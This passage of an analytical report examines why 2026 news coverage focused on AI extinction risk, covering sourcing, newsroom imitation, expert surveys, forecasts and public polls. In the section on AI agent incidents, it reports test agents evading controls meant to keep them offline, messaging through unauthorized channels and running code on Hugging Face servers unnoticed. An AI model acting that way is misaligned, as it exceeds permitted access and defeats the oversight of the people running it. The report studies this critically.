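Business people were the largest group apart from journalists, with a share close to that in the British study. But journalists supplied most of the interpretation. Zai and colleagues had expected journalists to be important because no election or parliamentary vote sets the timetable for the AI debate. Events trigger the coverage instead, which leaves journalists more freedom to decide what those events mean.

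This is evidence against the idea that companies simply dictate the news, although the coding doesn't show where journalists got their ideas. A reporter who has spent ten years interviewing technology executives may repeat their outlook without quoting anyone. The results also depend on the coding method. When Zai and colleagues used software to count speakers, politicians came first with 32.8 percent and journalists fell to 14.6 percent, mainly because the software looked for names and an author's name rarely appears in the text of her own article.

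The most common frame, at 35.5 percent, was that AI brings (or threatens) practical progress, followed by scientific uncertainty at 16 percent and economic consequences at 13.1 percent. Ethics was the least common of the six main frames. The "boon and bane" frame included both warnings of an AI apocalypse and the opposite belief, that AI will solve everything.

Business people and politicians were the most enthusiastic group when they used the boon and bane frame. Campaigners, ordinary citizens and experts from outside science leaned more towards apocalyptic views, but they had far fewer chances to speak. So in the two years before ChatGPT, the people with the best access to these newspapers were mostly promoting the benefits of AI. Vicsek and colleagues found a similar pattern in American newspapers.

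Reporters who rely on companies can therefore produce promotional or alarming coverage, depending on what people at the companies say. If a company publishes a cheerful announcement and then an alarming safety report, a busy reporter may summarise both.

### The insider who turns critic

An employee who resigns in protest is an attractive source to reporters. She knows the subject, seems to be speaking against her own financial interest, and is willing to be interviewed. Her warnings may also make her seem more competent. In the experiments in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, participants read short texts on subjects such as trekking in the Amazon. They tended to see information about threats, such as leeches that cause deep burns, as a sign that its source was competent.

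Several critics think journalists trusted the people who make AI too easily in September 2026. Ball found "remarkably" little questioning of where Coxon's claims came from, because journalists assumed that AI's makers must know best. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a chance of extinction above 10 percent was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball also quotes the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

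Bode (2026) is much harsher in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*. He points out that the *New York Times* presented Coxon as a brave rebel, even though Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and offered no evidence that AI was about to kill everyone. Bode leaves out that Coxon had previously worked at OpenAI and so had more than four months' experience in the industry.

Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, goes further and argues that working in the industry makes people *less* reliable commentators. That seems too strong. An employee of an AI company may well know whether managers ignored a failed safety test, which hardly anyone outside can know. But they have no direct knowledge of whether a machine that nobody has built yet will kill everyone. Reporters often have to rely on insiders for the first kind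 of claim, but they should ask for the reasoning behind the second, because viewers learn little from a percentage alone except how worried someone is.

### Claims that are hard to check

Few journalists can judge whether a forecast about superintelligence is plausible, but they can accurately report that somebody made it. "A researcher at Anthropic says AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone" is true if the researcher said so, even if the forecast is wrong. Attributing the forecast protects the newspaper from error, but leaves readers with much the same fear. Careful reporters can therefore spread claims they can't test, including optimistic ones, such as a chief executive's prediction that AI will cure cancer.

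Newspapers also have many frightening images for new technology. TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* reports that newspapers in the 1940s called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster" and warned that the monster might soon be in control. Researchers who study coverage of other technologies have found comparisons to Pandora's box, runaway trains and Frankenstein's monster so often that they use these names for standard frames.

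Such images can spread without an industry's help, and even against its wishes. TechCentral.ie traces the word "Frankenfood" to a letter that an English professor wrote to the *New York Times* in 1992. Others later coined "frankenfish" and "frankencorn". Companies that sold genetically modified crops presumably hated these words, and they had far more money than the professor to promote other ones. Scary stories about AI could likewise do well in the news even if AI companies would prefer different ones.

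James Lewis traces the fear of AI to the films that followed the atomic bomb, such as *The Day the Earth Stood Still* and *Dr. Strangelove*. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the American think tank CSIS, he describes "a self-reinforcing cycle of warnings", in which companies and commentators compete for attention by telling horror stories. Lewis is certain that the warnings about AI are nonsense. But he also says that nuclear war could have destroyed whole societies, so we can't judge whether a danger is real by the popularity of films about it. The films make an AI takeover easy to picture and, for an editor, easy to illustrate.

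### How newsrooms copy one another

Editors also watch what other editors do. Bennett chose the *New York Times* for his study partly because other American news organisations took more cues from it than from any other outlet. Following a leading newspaper saves work and gives an editor a good excuse if the story turns out to be silly. An editor would find it harder to explain missing a story that every rival has on its front page.

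Imitation can also make the amount of coverage depend on very small differences. Suppose ten newsrooms are considering an interview with a researcher who has just resigned from an AI company. The first will run it whatever the others do. The second will run it once one other newsroom has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, which waits for all the rest. The first newsroom's story prompts the second, those two prompt the third, and soon all ten have run it.

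If the second editor is slightly more cautious and waits until two others have run the story, the first newsroom publishes its interview and no one follows. The number of stories falls from ten to one, even though only one of the ten newsrooms has changed.

Real newsrooms don't follow such neat rules, but the example shows why near-identical headlines in competing newspapers are poor evidence of coordination. Imitation could easily have produced those O'Connell noticed after Coxon's resignation. It could also explain why the same warning gets little coverage one year and wide coverage a few years later, although a change in the world might explain that too.

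### Why coverage was positive and then changed

Negativity bias alone doesn't seem to explain the coverage. People probably liked bad news as much in 2016 as they did in 2026, but AI headlines don't appear to have been gloomy all along. Research available in the early years of ChatGPT suggested that AI news was "anything but dominated by negative angles and critical voices", according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

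The bias also doesn't explain differences between places. Soroka and colleagues found it on average across 17 countries, but Piper and Pearman found much gloomier AI coverage in North America than in the other regions they studied. Journalists' training, their freedom to criticise, or local attitudes to technology must matter as well.

One answer is that a product launch is newsworthy in its own right, because it is new, a famous company is behind it, and the company says it will change the world. The other is that editors can only choose from the stories available, so the same preferences can produce very different coverage. In an invented example covering two years, editors publish one in ten of the good-news stories that reach them and two in ten of the bad-news stories in both years.

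| | Good stories available | Bad stories available | Good stories published | Bad stories published | Bad share of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early year | 90 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| Later year | 60 | 40 | 6 | 8 | 57% |

Editors are twice as keen on bad news as on good news in both years. Coverage is mostly positive in the first year because there is little bad news, and mostly negative in the second because there is much more. The increase in bad news causes the change in coverage, and editors' preference for it exaggerates the change.

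So newsroom habits can explain the change in coverage only if something else changed too. AI systems may have begun to cause more accidents, experts may have become more worried, or companies may have started to issue more warnings. Zai and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that coverage of a new technology tends to be optimistic when nobody knows of any major accidents or damage. If this applies to AI, we would expect coverage to become more negative after the first serious incidents, even if newsrooms worked as before.

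### Why extinction and not bias?

Negativity bias also doesn't explain why extinction gets the dramatic headlines. A story about software that denies people mortgages because of their race is negative too, and it has real victims a reporter can interview.

The other news values explain the coverage better. Extinction threatens every reader, while many readers will assume that a biased hiring tool affects somebody else. Cost may also matter, because a reporter may need months of work, leaked documents and a lawyer to show that a company's software discriminates. An interview with a frightened researcher takes an afternoon, and a company would find it hard to sue over a prediction. Bode makes a political version of this argument, saying that extinction stories let outlets "chase clicks *without actually challenging wealth and power*".

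However, reporters wrote about present harms far more often than about extinction in the years for which we have counts. Newsroom incentives might explain why extinction stories get bigger headlines, but they can't have kept stories about discrimination out of the paper.

A news site could test part of this by randomly showing readers a headline about extinction, discrimination or lost jobs for the same article on several dangers of AI. It should record shares as well as clicks, since the most clicked headline may not be the most shared. Given the Upworthy results on fear, the extinction headline may not do best.

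Warnings about extinction may also get more coverage because the people who make them have better access to reporters. Some of them run AI companies or have won a Nobel prize, while the people who warn about discrimination tend to be academics, campaigners and those it has harmed. If reporters judge a claim by the importance of the person making it, warnings about extinction have an advantage regardless of readers' tastes.

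### Where habit and power overlap

The newsroom explanation is difficult to separate from elite control here. Reporters depend on powerful sources because it is quick and professionally safe. This dependence is both a newsroom habit and a form of elite influence, and the propaganda model includes it as the sourcing filter. Bennett treated the two explanations as compatible. He suggested that indexing helps an owner's preferences reach the newsroom "in a relatively benign vocabulary of press responsibility and balanced journalism", so an owner who wants news that suits the powerful does not have to ask for it.

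The two explanations still predict different coverage when powerful people change their message or disagree. If reporters simply follow important sources, they should spread reassurance as readily as alarm. They did so before ChatGPT, when executives mostly talked about benefits. If an elite wanted people to fear AI and controlled the coverage, equally important people should have trouble getting reassuring statements covered. Yet reporters have given plenty of space to Jeff Bezos saying pessimists are wrong and to Marc Benioff dismissing fears of extinction.

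Powerful organisations can also affect coverage without trying to. Evan Hubinger's warning got far more attention once he worked for Anthropic. The world had also changed by then, but his employer's fame surely helped. That fame would also draw attention to an employee's warning that the company wanted to suppress.

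## Does the coverage reflect what experts think and what AI systems have done?

The simplest explanation for the warnings is that informed people are worried and AI systems have done worrying things. Much of this is true. The typical AI researcher thinks extinction from AI is unlikely but possible, and in July 2026 AI agents broke into a real company's servers. But researchers gave about the same answer in 2016, so their opinions alone can't explain why extinction was front-page news in 2026.

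### What AI researchers think

The best-known evidence comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In 2023, the research group behind it, AI Impacts, wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI research venues. It got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Only 4 percent responded to a similar survey in 2025.

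In answer to one question, 1,321 people estimated how likely it was that future advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

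The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. For example, if five researchers answer 0, 1, 5, 15 and 60 percent, their median is 5 percent and their mean is 16.2 percent. A journalist can therefore truthfully write either that AI researchers put the risk at 5 percent or that they put it at 16 percent.

AI Impacts had asked a related question in 2016 and 2022, about the chance that very advanced AI would turn out "extremely bad" for humanity in the long run, with human extinction as an example. The median answer was 5 percent both times, but the mean rose from 9 to 14 percent, according to the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Since the median didn't change, most of this increase must have come from people who were already more worried than average. The share who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more also rose, from 49 to 69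 percent.

### The argument over 149 answers

The 2022 survey became famous in 2023 through the claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two critics of the technology industry, used the claim in a widely shared video called *The AI Dilemma*. Nirit Weiss-Blatt examined the survey's data in a Techdirt article, *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. Of the 738 researchers who took part, only 149 answered the question about extinction from AI, and another 162 answered a similar question about extinction from a failure to control AI. Weiss-Blatt added that only 81 people put the probability at 10 percent or more.

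Most of the almost 600 people who didn't answer the question never saw it, because AI Impacts gave each participant a random selection of questions to keep the survey short. In the 2023 survey, which worked the same way, on average 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it.

Asking a random subset of respondents makes a result less precise but doesn't bias it. If exactly half of the researchers willing to take the survey hold some opinion, a random sample of 149 of them will usually put the share between 42 and 58 percent, and a sample of 738 between 46 and 54 percent. The smaller sample is still large enough to tell a common opinion from a rare one.

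Weiss-Blatt's complaint about how people used the survey is stronger. The figure of 81 is half of the 162 people who got the question about control, where the median answer was 10 percent. The median on the plain extinction question was 5 percent, so fewer than half of the people who got that question can have answered 10 percent or more. Harris and Raskin's claim fits only the more alarming of the two results.

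The two medians are also inconsistent. Extinction from a failure to control AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it's only one way AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts suggests that the inconsistency arose by chance, since different people answered the two questions, or that respondents found the more specific scenario more believable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that researchers' answers to such surveys change substantially with the wording.

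A bigger worry is the 83 percent of invited researchers who didn't reply in 2022. If frightened researchers were more likely to take part, the survey exaggerates how frightened the field is. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by leaving risk out of the invitation. It also looked separately at respondents to the 2023 survey who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5 percent, which is good evidence that committed campaigners didn't produce the headline result. A few campaigners giving very high answers could still have raised the mean.

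*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University, asked nearly the same question before a public event on the subject, gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent. This shows how much self-selection might matter, since a poll of people who choose to attend an event about extinction will find many experts and non-experts who expect it.

Weiss-Blatt also objected that AI Impacts was funded by organisations worried about AI risk, and that its lead researcher, Katja Grace, shares that worry. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please any particular funder. The data are public and Weiss-Blatt was able to check them, whereas most opinions about AI in the news can't be checked this way.

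### Newer forecasts

The most useful recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys. The AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes.

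In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

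The institute's summary doesn't include the number of experts or the spread of their answers. But the medians alone show that much of the disagreement about danger could be disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The medians are also lower than many figures in the news, even though they are for an event that kills a tenth of humanity, which is far more likely than one that kills everybody.

The same experts think smaller disasters are likely. They gave a median 62 percent chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with the public's 35 percent. Yet experts are more hopeful than the public about AI overall. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the previous round, 57.5 percent of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive,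 compared with 42 percent of the public. Many experts expect both serious accidents and large benefits.

A second large study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), used the Delphi method, in which people rate risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. Its panel of 272 experts went through three rounds in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, and judged each of 24 risks more than 5 percent likely to have catastrophic results.

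NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the panel of 272 experts put the overall chance of catastrophe within five years at 10 percent if there are no further safeguards. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave the same figure for extinction, but the panel defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths *or* more than $100 billion in losses, so a very expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. NDTV's article puts the two figures side by side, and unless this difference is explained, readers will think the panel also gave a 10 percent chance of extinction.

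In early October, after the September panic, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. Almost two-thirds found it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29 percent expected it to be bad. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, most saw the main dangers in what people might do with AI and in its effects on society. These figures are rough because the poll was small and that report doesn't include a response rate.

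People inside AI companies often sound more alarmed. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates AI or slows it down. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists these figures and their different conditions in a note. No one has a comparable figure for the typical employee.

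In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, warn that AI could soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to help develop ways to slow it down. The statement doesn't mention extinction. Unlike a survey, it shows how many people agreed but not how many declined.

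### Can anyone check these numbers?

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks such percentages aren't science. Scientific claims have to be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments", she told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. If a researcher puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10 percent, humanity's survival would be consistent with her estimate, and extinction would leave nobody to check it. Neither outcome could show that she should have said 1 percent or 40 percent.

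Khlaaf also complains that people who give these numbers rarely explain how AI would kill everyone. When they do, other experts can dispute the explanation. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that a much smarter AI might trick a laboratory worker into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, answered that every ingredient, temperature and step would have to be right, and that the attempt would more likely fail.

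Forecasters reply that we can test the people who make forecasts, even when we can't test a particular forecast. If someone gives a 10 percent chance to each of 100 different events, about ten of them should happen. If 30 happen, we should trust that person's forecasts less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checks a year of AI forecasts in this way.

We can also check some of the expert panel's forecasts. In spring 2026 its median expert predicted that by the end of the year, AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. By 8 May, with more than seven months left, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. The experts had probably underestimated the pace of progress, which matters because their forecasts of catastrophe depend on it.

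But people who are good at predicting the results of software tests may not be good at predicting an existential catastrophe. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent, according to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. We can't judge which estimate is closer from a good record on ordinary questions.

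Grace makes a more modest defence. Governments have to decide whether to regulate AI, and any decision relies on a guess about the danger, even an unstated one. In her view, researchers' guesses are too rough to act on directly, but they refute the once common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. This seems right, though the surveys can't support much more than that.

Khlaaf's objection that nobody can test these estimates applies equally to the reassuring ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from less than 0.01 percent, by Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

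### What the AI agents did

The incidents of 2026 are better evidence than any percentage, because investigators could examine what happened. The most important was the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills. OpenAI published its investigation on 26 August. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, exchanged messages through unauthorized channels, and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They exposed a limited amount of private data, but OpenAI said customers' data was safe. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that the public couldn't use.

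The researchers running the test didn't know about the break-in while it was happening. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr adds that hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet and other AI developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

Experts drew different conclusions. Dario Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet. The Guardian asked other experts about this claim, and Moskovsky Komsomolets summarised their answers in Russian. Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, considered it absurd that the whole internet could be vulnerable. He pointed out that, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos could attack only small and poorly defended systems on its own. An engineer at Hugging Face blamed poor human supervision and OpenAI's enormous computing power.

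The break-in supports one claim in the argument that AI could cause human extinction, namely that AI agents sometimes evade their controls to finish a task. It doesn't show that they would harm people to finish one, or that they could defeat everyone who tried to stop them. A careful journalist could report the break-in as a serious failure of control without mentioning extinction.

People who expect such incidents may also see them where there are none. In November 2026, disruptions affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US aviation regulator. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that an unnamed contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible. The explanations so far are a router installation at the regulator, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft. IBTimes UK reports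 that neither officials nor the companies have produced evidence of malicious AI.

### What proportionate coverage would look like

Editors can't work out from a survey alone how much coverage a risk deserves. We judge other dangers partly by how many people they might kill, so even a 5 percent risk can deserve a lot of space. There are about 8.3 billion people in the world. If an existential catastrophe killed all of them, the worried group's 20 percent estimate would amount to an average of about 1.7 billion deaths, and the sceptics' 0.12 percent to about 10 million. But editors also need some reason to believe the probability, because otherwise anyone could get onto the front page by inventing a tiny chance of a huge disaster.

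Surveys are more helpful for deciding how to report the disagreement. Television producers often invite one guest from each side, which creates false balance if one side is more common than the other or if most people belong to neither. In the 2022 survey, 25 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, 48 percent gave it at least a 10 percent chance, and the other 27 percent were in between. A debate between LeCun and Nate Soares, who thinks that everyone dying is the most likely outcome, would present two ends of the field, and viewers might never learn that many researchers are uncertain. Only about one researcher in 20 gave extinction or disempowerment more than a 70 percent chance in 2023.

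Selective quotation can mislead people even when every quotation is accurate. Hubinger also said that "the risk from present models is low", and Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* included this. Without those words, a reader could think that he was afraid of current chatbots. Choosing whom to quote has a similar effect. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* fairly describes five people's opinions, but someone could have found five distinguished sceptics just as easily. The article does quote Geoffrey Hinton's admission that "nobody knows how to estimate" the risk, and almost any headline that gives a percentage for the risk would be better with that caveat.

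Reporters who ask a chatbot for the odds will get a false impression of agreement. In November 2026, Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 AI models. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, far narrower than the researchers' range of 0 to 70. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect what people have written, including the published surveys.

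Some critics don't want to take part in an argument about percentages. Ball reports the linguist Emily Bender's complaint that the news ignores people like her or puts them in a "sceptics box". Such critics might be invited to say that the risk is 1 percent and not 10, when they think extinction is the wrong subject. The magazine WIRED avoided this problem by asking specialists from several fields what worried them. According to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, Khlaaf named the use of AI in nuclear operations, a biologist dangerous pathogens, and a campaigner on economic security the effects of automation on workers.

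By this standard, coverage before 2025 doesn't look wildly disproportionate. In the count by Allaham and colleagues, harms such as lost jobs and deception got far more attention than extinction, and researchers in the Cybernews poll described the main dangers in a similar way. The September 2026 coverage is harder to defend as a reflection of expert opinion, because it reported a figure double the median answer to the 2023 survey and applied it to a single decade, although the survey question had no time limit.

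### Did coverage rise with incidents or with statements?

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July, but the big wave of extinction stories came only after Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September, seven weeks later. This timing suggests the break-in alone was not enough to cause the wave. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, writes that Coxon's resignation "largely" set it off. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) begins with what Coxon and Hubinger said and mentions the break-in later, as an example of what such people have long feared.

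The incidents probably still mattered, because they made the statements easier to believe. According to the Bloomberg article, people who expected a catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. The article begins its account of their return with the break-in. A resignation in the same words in 2024 might have received much less attention. Separating the two effects would require daily counts of stories about hacking and stories about extinction from July to September. If both counts rose in July and the extinction count rose again in September, the incidents and the statements would each have had an effect. If the extinction count hardly changed until Coxon resigned, the statements would account for most of the increase.

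Expert concern explains why journalists treat extinction as a respectable subject, and the incidents involving AI systems explain why they found it timely in 2026. Neither explains very well which warnings became big news. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a measured statement about losing control of AI, but the wave of extinction headlines followed a much starker post by one departing employee.

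## Do extinction stories change what the public worries about?

Editors choose stories partly by guessing what their audiences care about. By September 2026 many Americans had been afraid of AI for at least three years, so editors could reasonably expect them to read about extinction. Critics think these stories harm readers by making them forget what AI is already doing to them. Experiments have found little sign of this in ordinary readers, but nobody seems to have run a similar test on editors or legislators.

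### The distraction thesis

The distraction thesis is the claim that extinction warnings draw public concern away from present harms. The science journal *Nature* published a well-known version in a 2023 editorial, and AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reprints its two main objections to such warnings. One is that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race each other, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The other is that a small group of similar executives and technologists dominates the debate. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, the editorial concluded that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risks "are not constructive".

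The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders made a milder case that October in Schneier on Security's *AI Risks*. They warned against letting nightmare scenarios "strategically distract from more immediate concerns", such as racist policing and hiring systems that mark down women's CVs. They feared that apocalyptic predictions would use up the momentum for new rules, but thought society could deal with more than one problem at a time.

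Lennard was more suspicious in September 2026. She pointed out that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for a slowdown just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms. She wrote that, whatever the executives believed, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper by ethicists who object to people who predict distant disasters and to reporters who invite such predictions.

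These critics mix a claim about what ordinary people worry about with a claim about who sets the political agenda. *Nature*'s two objections are mostly about the agenda, so they could be right even if extinction stories didn't distract readers from problems like biased software. The two kinds of danger also don't have to compete for attention. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. For example, a law requiring companies to report accidents might help with both.

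### What happened when people read extinction headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about ordinary people in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through the website Prolific, balanced the samples by gender and ideology, and had nobody take part twice.

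In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another group read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, or how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings.

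| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
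| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of those would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

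The extinction headlines raised people's fear of a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They didn't make people less worried about present harms overall. Six of the seven estimates are increases, although only one is clearly different from zero. Perhaps the headlines made some people warier of AI in general.

The seventh estimate is the best evidence for the distraction thesis. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the threshold. The third experiment didn't find the same drop, though it was larger and had each participant rate every statement. Judging by its p-value, the true effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, which rules out a drop as big as the earlier one but not a small one. The question also asked how much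 present harms would matter *if* they happened. Someone who has just read about human extinction may find a biased hiring tool less terrible but still want the government to ban it.

In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is hard to take literally because existential harms could kill everyone. The ratings probably measure general unease better than they measure expected damage.

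### What the experiments leave untested

The participants read five headlines once. A month of front pages and television bulletins might have a much larger effect, or people might get used to the warnings and ignore them. The warnings may also have been less believable at the time of the experiments, two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

Extinction stories could also distract people by taking space from other stories. If a newspaper puts a researcher's warning on the front page and moves an investigation of facial recognition to page 12, fewer people will read the investigation. Those who miss it may never learn about a harm that would have worried them. An experiment that shows everyone headlines chosen by the experimenters can't detect this effect, because no editor decides what to leave out.

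The same problem arises with legislators. Suppose a committee has time for ten hearings on AI each year and usually holds one of them on extinction. After a wave of warnings it holds four, so the hearings on present harms fall from nine to six, even though voters are as worried about fraud and bias as ever. If the warnings instead persuade the committee to hold 15 hearings, 11 can be about present harms, two more than before. Researchers could count hearings, bills, research grants and front-page stories before and after September 2026 to find out which happened.

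*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the question as open for this reason. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. Hoes was careful in describing her own result, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" happening at the expense of attention to present problems.

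Polls from September 2026 give a little evidence about the harms Lennard had in mind. In an Associated Press poll, about two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. About 60 percent of voters supported limits on new data centres. So extinction warnings hadn't crowded out this concern by mid-September, but that was only about a week after Jacob Coxon resigned.

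### How afraid people were before September 2026

Long-running, comparable polls about AI are rare, according to Our World in Data. One of the few is by YouGov (2023), which asked 20,810 American adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Later results come from YouGov (2023), MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* and YouGov (2025).

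| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern fell in the two years after ChatGPT came out and then rose again, more than a year before the September headlines. Other worries rose with it. Between March and June 2025, the share of Americans very concerned about misleading deepfakes went from 58 to 63 percent, and the share very concerned about dependence on technology from 45 to 50 percent. If fear of extinction replaced other fears, we would expect these shares to fall. The share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry did fall, from 48 percent in August 2024 to 31 percent.

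General opinions of AI changed in a similar way. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then returned to 39 percent in 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in August 2026, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and young adults were increasingly worried about jobs.

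We shouldn't read too much into the exact percentages. People can call themselves "concerned" about extinction because they think it is likely, or because it would be terrible. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 62 percent thought the same about an act of God, and 25 percent about an alien invasion.

Comparisons with experts also suggest that the public's fear is mostly general pessimism. In the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, the public was gloomier than the experts about AI overall but thought a specific AI disaster much less likely.

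### Did the September warnings make people more afraid?

Three polls seem to show fear of extinction growing by 20 points in a year:

| Date | Statement people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 63% |
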